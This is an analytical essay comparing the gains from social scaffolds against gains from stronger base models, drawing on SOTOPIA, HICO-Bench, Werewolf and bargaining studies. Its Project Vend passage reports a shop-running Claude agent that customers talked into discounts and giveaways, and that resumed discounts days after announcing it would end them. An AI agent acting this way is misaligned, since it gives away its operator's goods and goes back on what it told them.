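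The PaLM scores also complicate the argument. Moving from 62 to 540 billion parameters added 8.3 points with the standard prompt and 27.0 with chain of thought. The 18.7-point difference is also how much more the larger model gained from chain of thought than the smaller one, because both comparisons use the same four scores. Any scaffold that helps stronger models more also increases the gain from upgrading the model, so someone who finds one has more reason to buy a better model than before.

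### The dispute over sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) places results like these in a wider pattern of abilities that are absent in small models and present in large ones. It counts a prompting technique as emergent if the technique doesn't help, or does harm, until the model is large enough. It puts the threshold for chain-of-thought prompting at around 100 billion parameters, although the technique already improved PaLM's performance on GSM8K at 62 billion.

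Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such jumps come from how researchers score the models. If a test counts only fully correct ten-digit sums, a model's score goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 34.9% as its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%. The ability then seems to appear suddenly. According to Quanta Magazine, when the three researchers switched to metrics that count correct digits in addition problems, larger models got more digits right and the jump disappeared. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains the effect with the curve x^n, which has the same form as c^k and looks like a sudden leap if sampled at only a few points.

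The objection applies to the three-step example above. If a scorer awards a third of a point for each completed step, the planner adds f(1 − c)/k and the upgrade adds g(1 − c). The planner then adds more whenever f exceeds k × g, whatever the value of c, and the threshold at 0.40 disappears because it depended on all-or-nothing scoring. All-or-nothing scoring often suits social tasks, since a guest who knows the place but not the time doesn't come to the party. But a threshold that exists only under one scoring rule reflects the task rather than the model's abilities.

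Scoring can't explain all of the results, though. If chain of thought had made every step of a small model's work slightly better, a strict test could have hidden the improvement but not turned it into a loss. And in the 2024 conversations, GPT-3.5 with the planning module still beat plain GPT-4 when partial credit was given, meeting 86.2% of the conditions against 74.8%.

Later work found jumps that remain under smoother metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two multiple-choice exams. It measured accuracy, the probability the model assigned to the right answer, and the squared error of its probabilities. All three improved sharply once the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, fell below a certain point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained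 to do addition from different random seeds and found that their results fell into two clusters, even with a continuous measure of error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. That seems right, so we have to check each claimed threshold separately.

Whether a model can follow a scaffold depends on its training, so size isn't the right measure of competence. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) reports that fine-tuning can teach much smaller models to reason step by step, at least within limited domains. Today's small models may well be able to follow scaffolds that much larger ones couldn't in 2022.

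### Writing a plan as well as following it

The planning module in the 2024 experiment requires more of a model than chain-of-thought prompting does, because the model has to write the reminders as well as act on them. A bad reminder could be worse than no reminder.

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) tested something similar with code, a non-social task. They started with a short program that prompts a model for several improved versions of a piece of code and keeps the best one. Then they ran the program on itself, so the model rewrote its own scaffold. They scored each new version by how well it found a hidden rule in strings of bits, some of them mislabelled.

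The average score rose over the first three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral. Only 3 of 25 GPT-3.5 runs improved by at least 3%. GPT-3.5 had started slightly ahead, at 65% against 61%, because some of GPT-4's more elaborate solutions timed out. GPT-3.5's ideas for improvement were mostly sensible, but its code was too simple or wrong.

GPT-4 could write better scaffolds, and they improved its results substantially. Zelikman and colleagues tested one of these scaffolds, written for the bit puzzle, on other problems without further changes. On 3SAT, a standard logic problem, GPT-4 scored 75.1% with it and 21.2% with the original program.

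A model may need to pass one capability threshold to use a scaffold and a higher one to design it. Reminding oneself to mention the time is far easier than writing a search algorithm, which may be why even Llama 2 gained from the planning module in conversation. A developer or a stronger model could write the plan for a model that can follow one but not write it.

### The format of the plan

A model can also fall below the minimum for one planner and clear it for another. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, compared software frameworks for running agents. In one experiment, on non-social questions, ten models answered without a plan, with a plan in the strict format that a framework called CrewAI requires, and with a plan in ordinary prose. These are four of the results on GSM8K, in percent:

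| Model | No plan | Strict format | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 13.0 | 3.4 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.6 | 60.3 | 71.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.2 | 80.7 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7 | 97.1 | 96.8 |

Qwen-7B broke CrewAI's strict format on 84.7% of the questions, so the framework couldn't read its plans. When allowed to write prose, the same model more than doubled its score. Someone who tried only CrewAI would have concluded that Qwen-7B was too weak for planning.

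The weakest model here gained the most from a prose plan, which is the reverse of the chain-of-thought pattern. Orogat and colleagues say formatting caused most of the harm that strict planning did to models below the frontier. That doesn't explain the result for GPT-4.1, which never broke the format and still lost more than 13 points with either kind of plan. Claude Opus 5 followed the format without trouble but didn't benefit from the plan. It was already getting almost everything right, so these questions can't show whether planning would help it on a harder task.

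Current frontier models can evidently follow a scaffold like this one. For them, the argument now depends on its other two premises.

### Social tasks

There is less evidence from social tasks for a minimum level of competence. In *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents*, Nakamori, Huang and Cheng (2025) had models play Werewolf, a party game in which two secret werewolves try to survive the votes of six villagers. The game is clearly social, and a win is a verified outcome. Their scaffold has each agent estimate the other players' roles, then choose whether to support likely allies or attack likely opponents.

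Nakamori and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also tried two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, but dropped both because neither could play the game properly. This fits the premise that a scaffold needs a competent model. But they don't describe what went wrong, and the models could have struggled with the output format, as Qwen-7B did, rather than with understanding other players.

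The parts of the scaffold suggest why competence matters. With GPT-4o mini as the werewolves, the full scaffold raised the win rate from 40% to 60%. Werewolves know who their partner is, so they can plan from reliable information. For the villagers, estimating roles without choosing a strategy lowered the win rate from 60% to 45%, while choosing a strategy without estimating roles raised it to 80%. The agents' estimates of who was a werewolf had an average accuracy of about 0.30, barely above the 0.25 they would have scored by treating all four roles as equally likely. A planner that starts from bad guesses about other people can make an agent worse, however well the agent follows the plan. Each win rate comes from only 30 games, so differences of 15 or 20 points could be chance.

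*Collab-Overcooked* (2025) is a cooking game that forces two agents to cooperate. They work in separate kitchens and can pass things only over a shared counter, and only one of them knows the recipe. If that agent doesn't explain what it needs, or the other misunderstands, they can't make the dish.

*The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents*, a 2025 workshop paper, uses this game to compare models of different sizes, paired with themselves and with one another. When the scaffold clearly told the agents how to collaborate, larger models did better. Without those instructions, models struggled to work out their own method, and larger models no longer reliably did better.

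This is the most relevant of these results because it comes from varying both the model and the scaffold on a social task. It supports the idea that missing scaffolding can hold back a capable model, and that a larger model may not supply what is missing. But under the threshold argument, developers should improve the model first and then the scaffold, whereas in Collab-Overcooked the scaffold had to come first, and a larger model helped once it was in place. The researchers also wrote the instructions, so the result shows the effect of having someone who already knows how to cooperate explain it to the agents, which is more help than a prompt to make a plan.

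Orogat and colleagues also tested coordination, with up to 100 agents that could message only their neighbours in a network. The agents had to solve problems such as agreeing on a single value. They reached consensus consistently only when every agent could message every other. Orogat and colleagues conclude that the layout of the network governs coordination, "not agent intelligence". But they used the same model in all the runs, so the experiment can't show that a more intelligent one would have failed too. The agents had enough rounds for information to cross the whole network, and a better model might have passed it on more reliably.

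### Omissions after an upgrade

The argument also depends on omissions being the main remaining failure and on better models not fixing them. Wei and colleagues checked something close to this when they read 45 wrong answers that the 62-billion-parameter PaLM gave with chain-of-thought prompting. The model misunderstood the problem in 20, left out a step in 18, and made other errors in 7, so omissions were common but not the majority.

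The larger PaLM then fixed a substantial share of all three kinds. One problem was to find the final price of a grocery order with a 25% fee, a delivery charge and a tip. The smaller model left out the tip, while the larger one included everything. Leaving out the tip is much the same mistake as inviting someone to a party without giving the time. An invitation depends more than an arithmetic problem does on what the listener needs to know, but the fix came from a general upgrade, which counts against the idea that only a planner can repair omissions.

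Models also make mistakes that a plan doesn't prevent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and had them keep a running total. This isn't a social task, and it requires no planning, because each turn tells the model exactly what to do. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, was less than 50% likely to still be right after 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns. A planner wouldn't have helped, because the models already had the plan and made their mistakes in carrying it out.

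Increasing model size did not fix one of the causes. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record of earlier turns, even the larger models made more errors later on. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this problem, so a different kind of upgrade could fix it. A scaffold might also fix it by correcting the record before the model reads it, since accuracy at turn 100 was much higher with an error-free record. The scaffold would need a way to tell which entries are wrong, which is easy for a running total and much harder for a note about what Ben agreed to on Thursday.

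## What social scaffolds add to recent models

A scaffold can change how the model handles the conversation in which Ben agrees to something, though it may have no way to check a note about what he agreed to. Researchers tested several such scaffolds on social tasks in 2025 and 2026. Most of the scores are goal ratings from SOTOPIA, and a few are verified outcomes.

### Conversation as tool use

Developers now train models to work through long series of tool calls, reading each result before deciding what to do next. Chen and colleagues tested whether this training also helps in conversation when a scaffold, which they call Tool-Mediated Interaction, presents the conversation in the same format.

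Chat software normally stores the model's utterances as assistant messages and the partner's replies as user messages. If the model reasons before it speaks, the software drops that reasoning before the next turn. In Tool-Mediated Interaction, the model speaks by calling a tool named *interact*, with its utterance as the input. The scaffold passes the utterance to the partner, which runs on a separate model, and returns the reply as the tool's result. The whole conversation is then formatted as one unfinished task, so the earlier reasoning stays in the prompt. The task instructions are otherwise nearly identical, and the model's weights don't change.

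This is the scaffold that raised goal ratings on SOTOPIA-Hard by 0.47 for Qwen3.8-Flash and 0.32 for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, with GPT-4o as both partner and judge. The bargaining results are better evidence, because a rule decides who succeeded. The agent plays a buyer answering a Craigslist listing, and GPT-6-Luna plays the seller. A deal counts only if both sides confirm the same price in consecutive messages, and the buyer succeeds if that price is at or below its target. Chen and colleagues also calculate the buyer's margin, where the midpoint lies halfway between the two sides' target prices:

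margin = (midpoint − agreed price) / (midpoint − buyer's target)

A buyer who pays exactly its target price gets 1. One who pays the midpoint, or makes no deal, gets 0.

| | Success, ordinary conversation | Success, tool format | Margin, ordinary conversation | Margin, tool format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 13.2% | 28.8% | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 7.2% | 16.0% | 0.38 | 0.51 |

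DeepSeek in the tool format did slightly better than Qwen in ordinary conversation (16.0% against 13.2%), much as GPT-3.5 with the planning module had slightly outperformed plain GPT-4. The lead is again small, at a little under twice its standard error, and the two are level on margin.

Qwen, the better bargainer, gained 15.7 percentage points, and DeepSeek gained 8.8. The difference, an interaction effect of nearly 7 points, is about three times its standard error, counting only the variation between repeats. This suggests that stronger models get more out of a scaffold when gains are measured in percentage points. Both success rates rose by a factor of about 2.2, however, so the scaffold helped the two models equally in relative terms.

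The lower prices came mostly from lower opening offers. In negotiations that always ended in a deal, opening offers in the tool format were lower than those in ordinary conversation by 3.7% of the listing price. Agents using the tool format then conceded 1.8% more while bargaining, but still paid about 2% less. The reasoning that Chen and colleagues read mentioned leaving room to bargain in both formats, but the opening prices differed. This fits the premise that capable models often identify the right action but fail to take it.

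Keeping the earlier reasoning explains little of the improvement. When Chen and colleagues kept Qwen's reasoning in an ordinary conversation, its goal rating was 8.01, slightly lower than when the software discarded the reasoning (8.19). Its bargaining margin rose from 0.51 to 0.57, about a quarter of the gain from the full scaffold. They couldn't run this control on DeepSeek, which keeps its reasoning only when calling tools. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the improvement either, since both models wrote about 60% less reasoning per decision when bargaining in the tool format.

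The remaining explanation is the format itself, which most likely matters because developers trained these models heavily on tool calls. If so, a model without that training might gain nothing, whatever its size, but Chen and colleagues didn't test such a model.

The gains elsewhere were smaller. In a persuasion task where the partner could donate up to $2, average donations rose from $0.68 to $0.76 with Qwen and from $0.67 to $0.69 with DeepSeek. The DeepSeek increase is no bigger than the variation between repeats.

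One SOTOPIA scene also shows that a goal rating can rise without the agent getting any closer to its goal. The agent has to persuade someone to come on a weekend trip, and it failed every time in both formats. With the tool format, Qwen more often got a concrete plan for some later trip (13 times out of 15, against 6 with the other format), and the judge gave it a higher score. Chen and colleagues chose this scene because the scaffold's rating gains there were among the largest and most consistent.

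### Imagining the reply

Other scaffolds have the model predict how its partner will react before it speaks. The simplest is Foresee and Act, from *Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The agent drafts an action, a model predicts the situation that would follow, including how the other person would interpret it, and the agent then revises its draft. The prediction covers only one step.

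In *SocialDreamer*, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate version. Their scaffold keeps a list of possible situations, each with a probability. Each entry records the physical circumstances, what each person has been able to observe, and what each might believe and want. For every action the agent considers, the scaffold predicts several possible replies and the outcome of each. A model rates how far each outcome would advance the agent's goal, and the agent refines its action using those ratings.

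When the real reply arrives, the scaffold updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that Ben is too busy to meet and that he doesn't want to. It predicts that a busy Ben would suggest another day 60% of the time, and an unwilling Ben 20% of the time. Ben suggests another day. The probability that he is merely busy is now:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

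Sun and colleagues tested the scaffold on 90 SOTOPIA-Hard tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the agent, GPT-6.1 Terra the partner and GPT-6.2 Sol the judge.

| | Goal rating |
|---|---|
| Direct reply, no added scaffold | 3.44 |
| Foresee and Act | 3.58 |
| SocialDreamer without predicted replies or updating | 3.93 |
| SocialDreamer without updating | 4.21 |
| SocialDreamer | 4.49 |

The most reduced version still describes the situation in a structured way and predicts where each action would lead, and it achieved nearly half of the 1.05-point gain. Predicting replies and updating the probabilities added 0.28 each. SocialDreamer needs many more model calls than a direct reply, so some of its gain could come from the extra computation. But Foresee and Act also uses extra calls and gained only 0.14.

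SocialDreamer got its higher bargaining rating by closing more deals (35 of 45, compared with 17 of 45 for Foresee and Act). Its average rating on completed deals was slightly lower (3.26 against 3.35), and its score for financial and material benefits across all tasks was −0.26, against 0.38 for direct replies. Tool-Mediated Interaction made agents open with lower offers and pay less, while SocialDreamer made them more willing to concede, yet the goal rating rose in both cases. A buyer who badly wants an item may be happy to concede. In tasks where two sides compete to divide something, SocialDreamer did worse than the simpler methods.

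Sun and colleagues used a single agent model, so their experiment can't show whether a stronger one would gain more or less. Zhou and colleagues tried o3, o1, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick as agents and as predictors, always with GPT-4o as the partner. Most agent-predictor pairings did better than the agent alone, by up to 18%, but some did about the same or worse. Llama 4 didn't always benefit, even from a predictor that had helped other agents.

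Skill as an agent differed from skill as a predictor. On its own, GPT-4.1 scored well above Llama 4 (6.04 against 4.52), but the two were almost equally useful as predictors (6.34 against 6.36). When o3 makes the predictions for Llama 4, the improvement isn't purely a scaffold gain, because a second, stronger model does part of the reasoning.

### What knowing the partner's goal is worth

The same problem affects a test on a much smaller model. *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Xia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scaffold called stochastic theory of mind. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. The scaffold lists three to five goals the partner might have and updates their probabilities after each utterance. It steers the agent towards asking questions unless one goal stands out as the most likely, in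 which case the agent acts on it.

Qwen2.5-7B did the talking, but GPT-4o drew up the list and judged how well each utterance fitted each goal. GPT-4o was also the partner and the judge. Xia and colleagues included a version in which the agent simply learns the partner's real goal, as well as several stronger models with no scaffold:

| Goal rating | All of SOTOPIA | SOTOPIA-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.71 | 5.90 |
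| With stochastic theory of mind | 7.32 | 5.93 |
| With the partner's real goal | 7.62 | 6.14 |
| GPT-4o, no added scaffold | 8.19 | 6.97 |

On the hard tasks, the scaffold added 0.03. Giving the model its partner's real goal added only 0.24, so lacking that information can't have been this model's main limitation. Switching to GPT-4o added 1.07. The switch also added more than the scaffold on the full set (1.48 versus 0.61), although GPT-4o was the judge and may have scored its own outputs too high.

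A defender of the threshold argument could say that Qwen2.5-7B is below the threshold. That would explain the hard tasks, where the model may know the partner's goal and still be unable to use it. But it would be an equally good reason to buy the better model, and this experiment doesn't show that scaffolding would compare more favorably with an upgrade if the starting model were stronger.

### Prompting and training

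*Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Hwang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of a prompt from what training adds. The two-step prompt is a scaffold change that requires no training. The model first writes down what it and its partner seem to believe, want and feel, then uses those notes to write its next utterance.

Their main method, ToMA, also changes the model's weights. At a given point in a conversation, the model writes two sets of such notes and two possible utterances for each. The researchers simulate up to four more turns from every combination, and a second model scores how well both speakers do. They keep the combinations that score at least 9 out of 10, or the best one if none does, and fine-tune the first model on them.

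GPT-5-mini judged the conversations, and each model talked to a copy of itself. The scores are the average for both speakers on SOTOPIA-Hard:

| | Plain | Two-step prompt | Prompt and training | Scaffold gain | Further gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.96 | 5.27 | 5.88 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.26 | 5.86 | 6.32 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.22 | 4.80 | 5.68 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
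| GPT-5-nano | 6.24 | 6.67 | | 0.43 | |

The prompt helped all four models, including GPT-5-nano, the strongest, and training then added a further gain that was about as large or larger. The difference between the first and third columns therefore overstates the effect of theory of mind, because part of it came from practice on similar tasks.

*Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with Qwen3.5-4B. Across all of SOTOPIA, an instruction to be concise raised the model's goal rating from 4.33 to 4.69, while training it on feedback about its own utterances raised the rating to 5.61. On the hard tasks, the instruction alone added 0.40. The instruction therefore helped about as much as some of the theory-of-mind prompts, though the ratings came from different judges.

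### Scores from different studies

These results use different scales, so they can't all be ranked together. The table shows goal ratings on SOTOPIA-Hard before anyone added a social scaffold or further training.

| | Agent | Partner | Judge | Goal rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 8.09 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-6.1 Terra | GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.44 |
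| Gong and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 3.46 |
| Xia and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 5.90 |
| Hwang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 5.26 |

Two closely related DeepSeek models score 4.65 points apart, and one of them appears no better than a model with 4 billion parameters. The studies use different partners and judges, and slightly different tasks. Even Qwen2.5-7B's own score differs by 0.64 between studies, which is more than the two-step prompt added to any model on these tasks.

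Comparing gains instead of scores only partly solves the problem. SocialDreamer added 1.05 points, while Tool-Mediated Interaction added 0.32 to DeepSeek, which started at 8.09 and could gain at most 1.91. As a share of the distance to a perfect 10, the two gains are almost the same, at 16% and 17%.

### Memory over many conversations

*Lifelong-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) tested repeated interactions, like those between real colleagues and friends. It put pairs of characters through up to 40 SOTOPIA episodes in a row, each with new goals, and varied what the agents remembered. It used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, all now old, as the agents and GPT-4 as the judge.

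When the scaffold gave the agents full transcripts of every earlier episode, goal ratings and believability fell over successive episodes, and GPT-4o did worst. The agents confused themselves with the other character or pursued a goal from an earlier scene. Goel and Zhu then replaced each transcript with a 200- to 300-word summary of what had happened, which negotiating techniques had worked and what the agent had learned about the other person. With the summaries, GPT-4o's and Gemini's ratings stayed close to the top of the scale throughout, and Llama's declined much less.

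The model that looked weakest under one memory scaffold was among the best under another. That is a large scaffold gain, but it may have little to do with remembering people. Most episodes didn't depend on earlier ones, as Goel and Zhu point out, so an agent with no memory might have done just as well. The summaries may have helped mainly because they were shorter.

Five more scenes, which Goel and Zhu wrote by hand, did require the agent to use what it had learned earlier. Goal ratings dropped sharply for every model, even with summaries, while human players kept up their scores. Either the summaries left out information the models needed, or the models had that information and didn't use it. A better memory scaffold would fix only the first problem.

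### Persuading without planning

Several of these scaffolds assume that an agent does better if it works out what the other person knows and wants. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this.

The study used a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. There are nine facts about the proposals, and the target doesn't know four of them. Revealing two particular facts will persuade the target. If the persuader reveals everything, the target switches to a different proposal that the persuader doesn't want either. In the hidden version, the persuader has to ask what the target knows and values. In the revealed version, the persuader sees this on screen.

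The first target was a program that ignores rhetoric and always picks the best proposal given its values and what it has learned, so the outcome is verified. OpenAI's o3 played 200 games with no added scaffold. Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with people, who first played assigned values and later acted on their own values.

| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
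| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Program | Humans | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | Humans | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | Humans | 37% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out what the target thought. It asked fewer questions than human players (4.7 per game versus 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts. Against people, it did at least as well as human persuaders while asking hardly any questions. In the hidden games with assigned values, what o3 told people would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time.

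If a plain model can persuade people without working out what they think, it may not need a scaffold that makes it work that out. The gains from SocialDreamer or the two-step prompt might then come from something else, such as a chance to reconsider a first draft.

A defender can point to the first row of the table, where o3's success in the game rose from 6% to 65% when the prompt included the target's knowledge and values, with no change to the weights. A scaffold that gathered this information reliably could produce a very large gain. Moore and colleagues also allow that o3's failure may have come from limits in multi-step planning, working memory or keeping track of who knows what, which planning modules and memory are supposed to address.

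But the revealed version represents a perfect scaffold, which nobody has built. A real one would have to get the information through the same conversation in which o3 failed to get or use it. It might also help less with people, who often volunteer what they know. The difference between 51% and 66% with assigned values isn't statistically significant. The increase from 43% to 94% for o3 with people's own values is significant, but it is based on 23 and 18 games and is no longer significant when Moore and colleagues include the games they had excluded.

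How much a social scaffold adds depends largely on how forthcoming the other person is. A colleague arranging a meeting will probably mention that she can only do Thursday after three, but a seller won't volunteer the lowest price she would take, and an agent that never asks about it or infers it will overpay.

### Has anyone found a threshold?

Hwang and colleagues come close to a threshold test in one comparison, between the gain from a scaffold and the gain from moving to a larger model in the same family. For Qwen2.5-3B on the hard tasks, the two-step prompt added 0.31 and moving to the 7-billion-parameter version added 0.30. On the full set of tasks, the prompt added 0.68 and the larger model added 2.01. Each agent talked to a copy of itself, so the larger model also had a larger partner, which probably makes the upgrade look better than it was. Hwang and colleagues tested no larger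 Qwen model as the agent, so their results don't show how the two gains would compare at larger sizes.

Zhou and colleagues report the result that most clearly fits the capability-threshold argument. They gave four sizes of Qwen3 the same 100 questions about what characters in a story believe, such as where Anna will look for a ball that Tom moved after she put it in a box and left. The scaffold added a structured account of who had seen what, which o3 had written in advance. The questions are about people, but the model isn't in a conversation where anyone has to understand or agree to what it says, so these aren't social tasks in the sense used here.

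| Model size (parameters) | Without account | With account | Scaffold gain | Gain from next size up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 48% | 50% | 2 | −4 |
| 7 billion | 44% | 45% | 1 | 31 |
| 32 billion | 75% | 88% | 13 | 2 |
| 80 billion | 77% | 91% | 14 | |

Moving to a bigger model helps far more than adding the scaffold at 7 billion parameters, but less than adding it at 32 billion. The threshold argument predicts this pattern, and a model plausibly has to be fairly capable before it can use the kind of account the scaffold provides. But Zhou and colleagues say that four models are too few to establish a scaling law, and with 100 questions, the scores have standard errors of roughly three to five points. Because o3 wrote the accounts, the larger models were also using a stronger model's work.

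A useful account evidently doesn't have to come from the best model, at least for short stories with clear facts. In a related test, o3-mini's accounts raised o1's accuracy from 83.5% to 94.3%, slightly more than o1's own accounts did, even though o3-mini answers these questions less accurately than o1.

None of the experiments with live conversation covers enough models from one family to repeat this test. The bargaining task that Chen and colleagues used would suit it, because the outcome is verified and running 600 negotiations per model and format, as they did, would keep the standard error of each success rate below about two percentage points. Testing four sizes of one model in both formats against the same seller would show whether adding the scaffold raises the success rate more than moving to a larger model anywhere in that range.

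### A shop run by Claude

Outside the laboratory, developers have little reason to change one thing at a time. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the first month. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and could search the web, send emails, keep notes and deal with customers over Slack.

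The shop lost money, partly for social reasons. Customers talked the agent into giving them discount codes, and it gave some goods away. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff and so qualified for the staff discount, the agent announced that it would end discounts, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic thought many of the mistakes happened because the agent needed more scaffolding, such as more careful prompts and better business tools.

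In a second report that December, Anthropic described a much healthier business, with few loss-making weeks. The agent now had a system for keeping customer records and could see what it had paid for its stock. It also had to follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer. Anthropic considered these one of the most useful changes. A second agent, acting as chief executive, seems to have helped much less, since it approved most requests to treat customers leniently.

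Over the same period, Anthropic replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The two reports therefore cover the old model with the old scaffold and newer models with a new scaffold, but neither of the other two combinations. The people who watched the shop believed the new procedures made most of the difference, and they may well be right. Running Sonnet 3.7 under those procedures for a month could have helped test this.

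## The case that the base model still decides social results

People who watched Anthropic's shop mostly credited its recovery to the new procedures. Someone who thinks the base model determines the results could agree and still expect the procedures to be temporary. If a later Claude checks an item's cost on its own before quoting a price, it won't need a rule requiring the check.

### The absorption argument

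A well-known precursor of this view is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Sutton describes how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but progress levelled off, and general methods that could use more computing power, mainly search and learning, overtook the hand-built ones.

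The essay is older than language-model agents, but its argument readily applies to them. The planning module in the 2024 experiment encodes the human knowledge that someone arranging an event should stop and work out what the guests need to know. If training teaches the model this, the module adds nothing. Its gain was real, but it only gave developers early access to an ability that a later model would have had anyway.

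Developers now train models to reason before they answer, which used to take chain-of-thought prompting, and Claude Opus 5 did no better on school maths problems with a plan than without one. But maths isn't a social task, and it is unusually easy to train on because a program can check the answers. The argument applies to social tasks only if stronger models do much better on them in an unchanged scaffold and developers can train the relevant skills into the weights.

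### Thirteen models in the same scaffold

The best evidence that more capable models do better on social tasks comes from HICO-Bench (Hidden Information and Checkable Outcomes), the benchmark Kang and colleagues used to check highly rated conversations more strictly. In one of their examples, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with tomorrow's client pitch. Leo could review her slides or present in her place. Which would help depends on whether Maya can attend, and only Maya knows that. "Don't worry, I'll take over" sounds kind, but it is a mistake if she can present and only wants him to review her slides.

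Each of the 180 scenarios has two versions with the same public description. The versions differ in one private fact, which Kang and colleagues chose so that no plan is right in both. For example, Maya can attend in one version but not in the other. An agent that makes the same offer in both versions must fail in one of them, however charmingly it words the offer.

The scenarios cover six kinds of everyday coordination, such as splitting a bill, finding a shared time and approving a request. The right result isn't always an agreement. In one, a client asks a consultant for a free extra hour of review. The consultant should approve it if they have authority to give away two hours, but should refer the client to the head of the agency if they have no such authority.

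When the conversation ends, each agent fills in a form with the plan it thinks they agreed on, without seeing the other's form. Two checks follow:

- *Feasibility* is a check by a program. The two forms must match, the outcome must be of the right kind (agreement, refusal or referral), and the terms must satisfy both sides' private conditions.
- *Integrity* is a check by a judge model, Qwen3.8-Max, of whether the conversation supports the forms. A conversation fails if it contains an uncorrected factual error such as invented authority, if it goes round in circles, if the forms contradict what the agents said, or if text meant for the form leaks into the dialogue.

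A conversation that passes both Feasibility and Integrity is a *Verified Success*. Only Feasibility is verified in the strict sense used here, because Integrity depends on a judge.

Thirteen models each played 240 tasks (60 test scenarios, two worlds, two roles), always with Qwen3-8B as the partner. The last column gives the share of conversations with a goal rating of 8 or more that were not Verified Successes.

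| Model | Feasibility | Integrity | Verified Success | Goal rating | Highly rated but failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6% | 25.8% | 20.4% | 7.47 | 69.9% |
| MiniMax M3 | 58.3% | 62.5% | 50.4% | 9.18 | 45.3% |
| GPT-4o | 62.1% | 63.3% | 51.3% | 9.12 | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.8% | 56.7% | 52.1% | 9.61 | 46.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.2% | 62.9% | 54.6% | 9.21 | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.3% | 66.3% | 59.2% | 9.44 | 38.7% |
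| Qwen3.8-Max | 72.5% | 69.6% | 60.8% | 9.62 | 38.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.1% | 72.9% | 63.8% | 9.38 | 33.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0% | 77.9% | 66.3% | 9.52 | 31.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.8% | 75.8% | 67.1% | 9.65 | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 9.63 | 23.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.5% | 86.3% | 80.8% | 9.75 | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.1% | 86.7% | 82.5% | 9.54 | 16.7% |

Going from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra, both from OpenAI, adds almost 30 points, with a standard error of about 4 points. Each scenario supplies four tasks, but even if those four always succeeded or failed together, the standard error would only double, to about 8 points. Most of the gain doesn't depend on the judge, because Feasibility alone rises by 25 points.

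The choice of partner makes this gain more impressive. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-3.5 played all the background characters, which may have held back the GPT-4 agent. In HICO-Bench, the partner is the weakest model in the table, but the gain is large anyway. A good agent can evidently make up for a lot of confusion in its partner, at least when the partner only has to agree and fill in a form and doesn't have to carry out the plan.

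### What goal ratings hide

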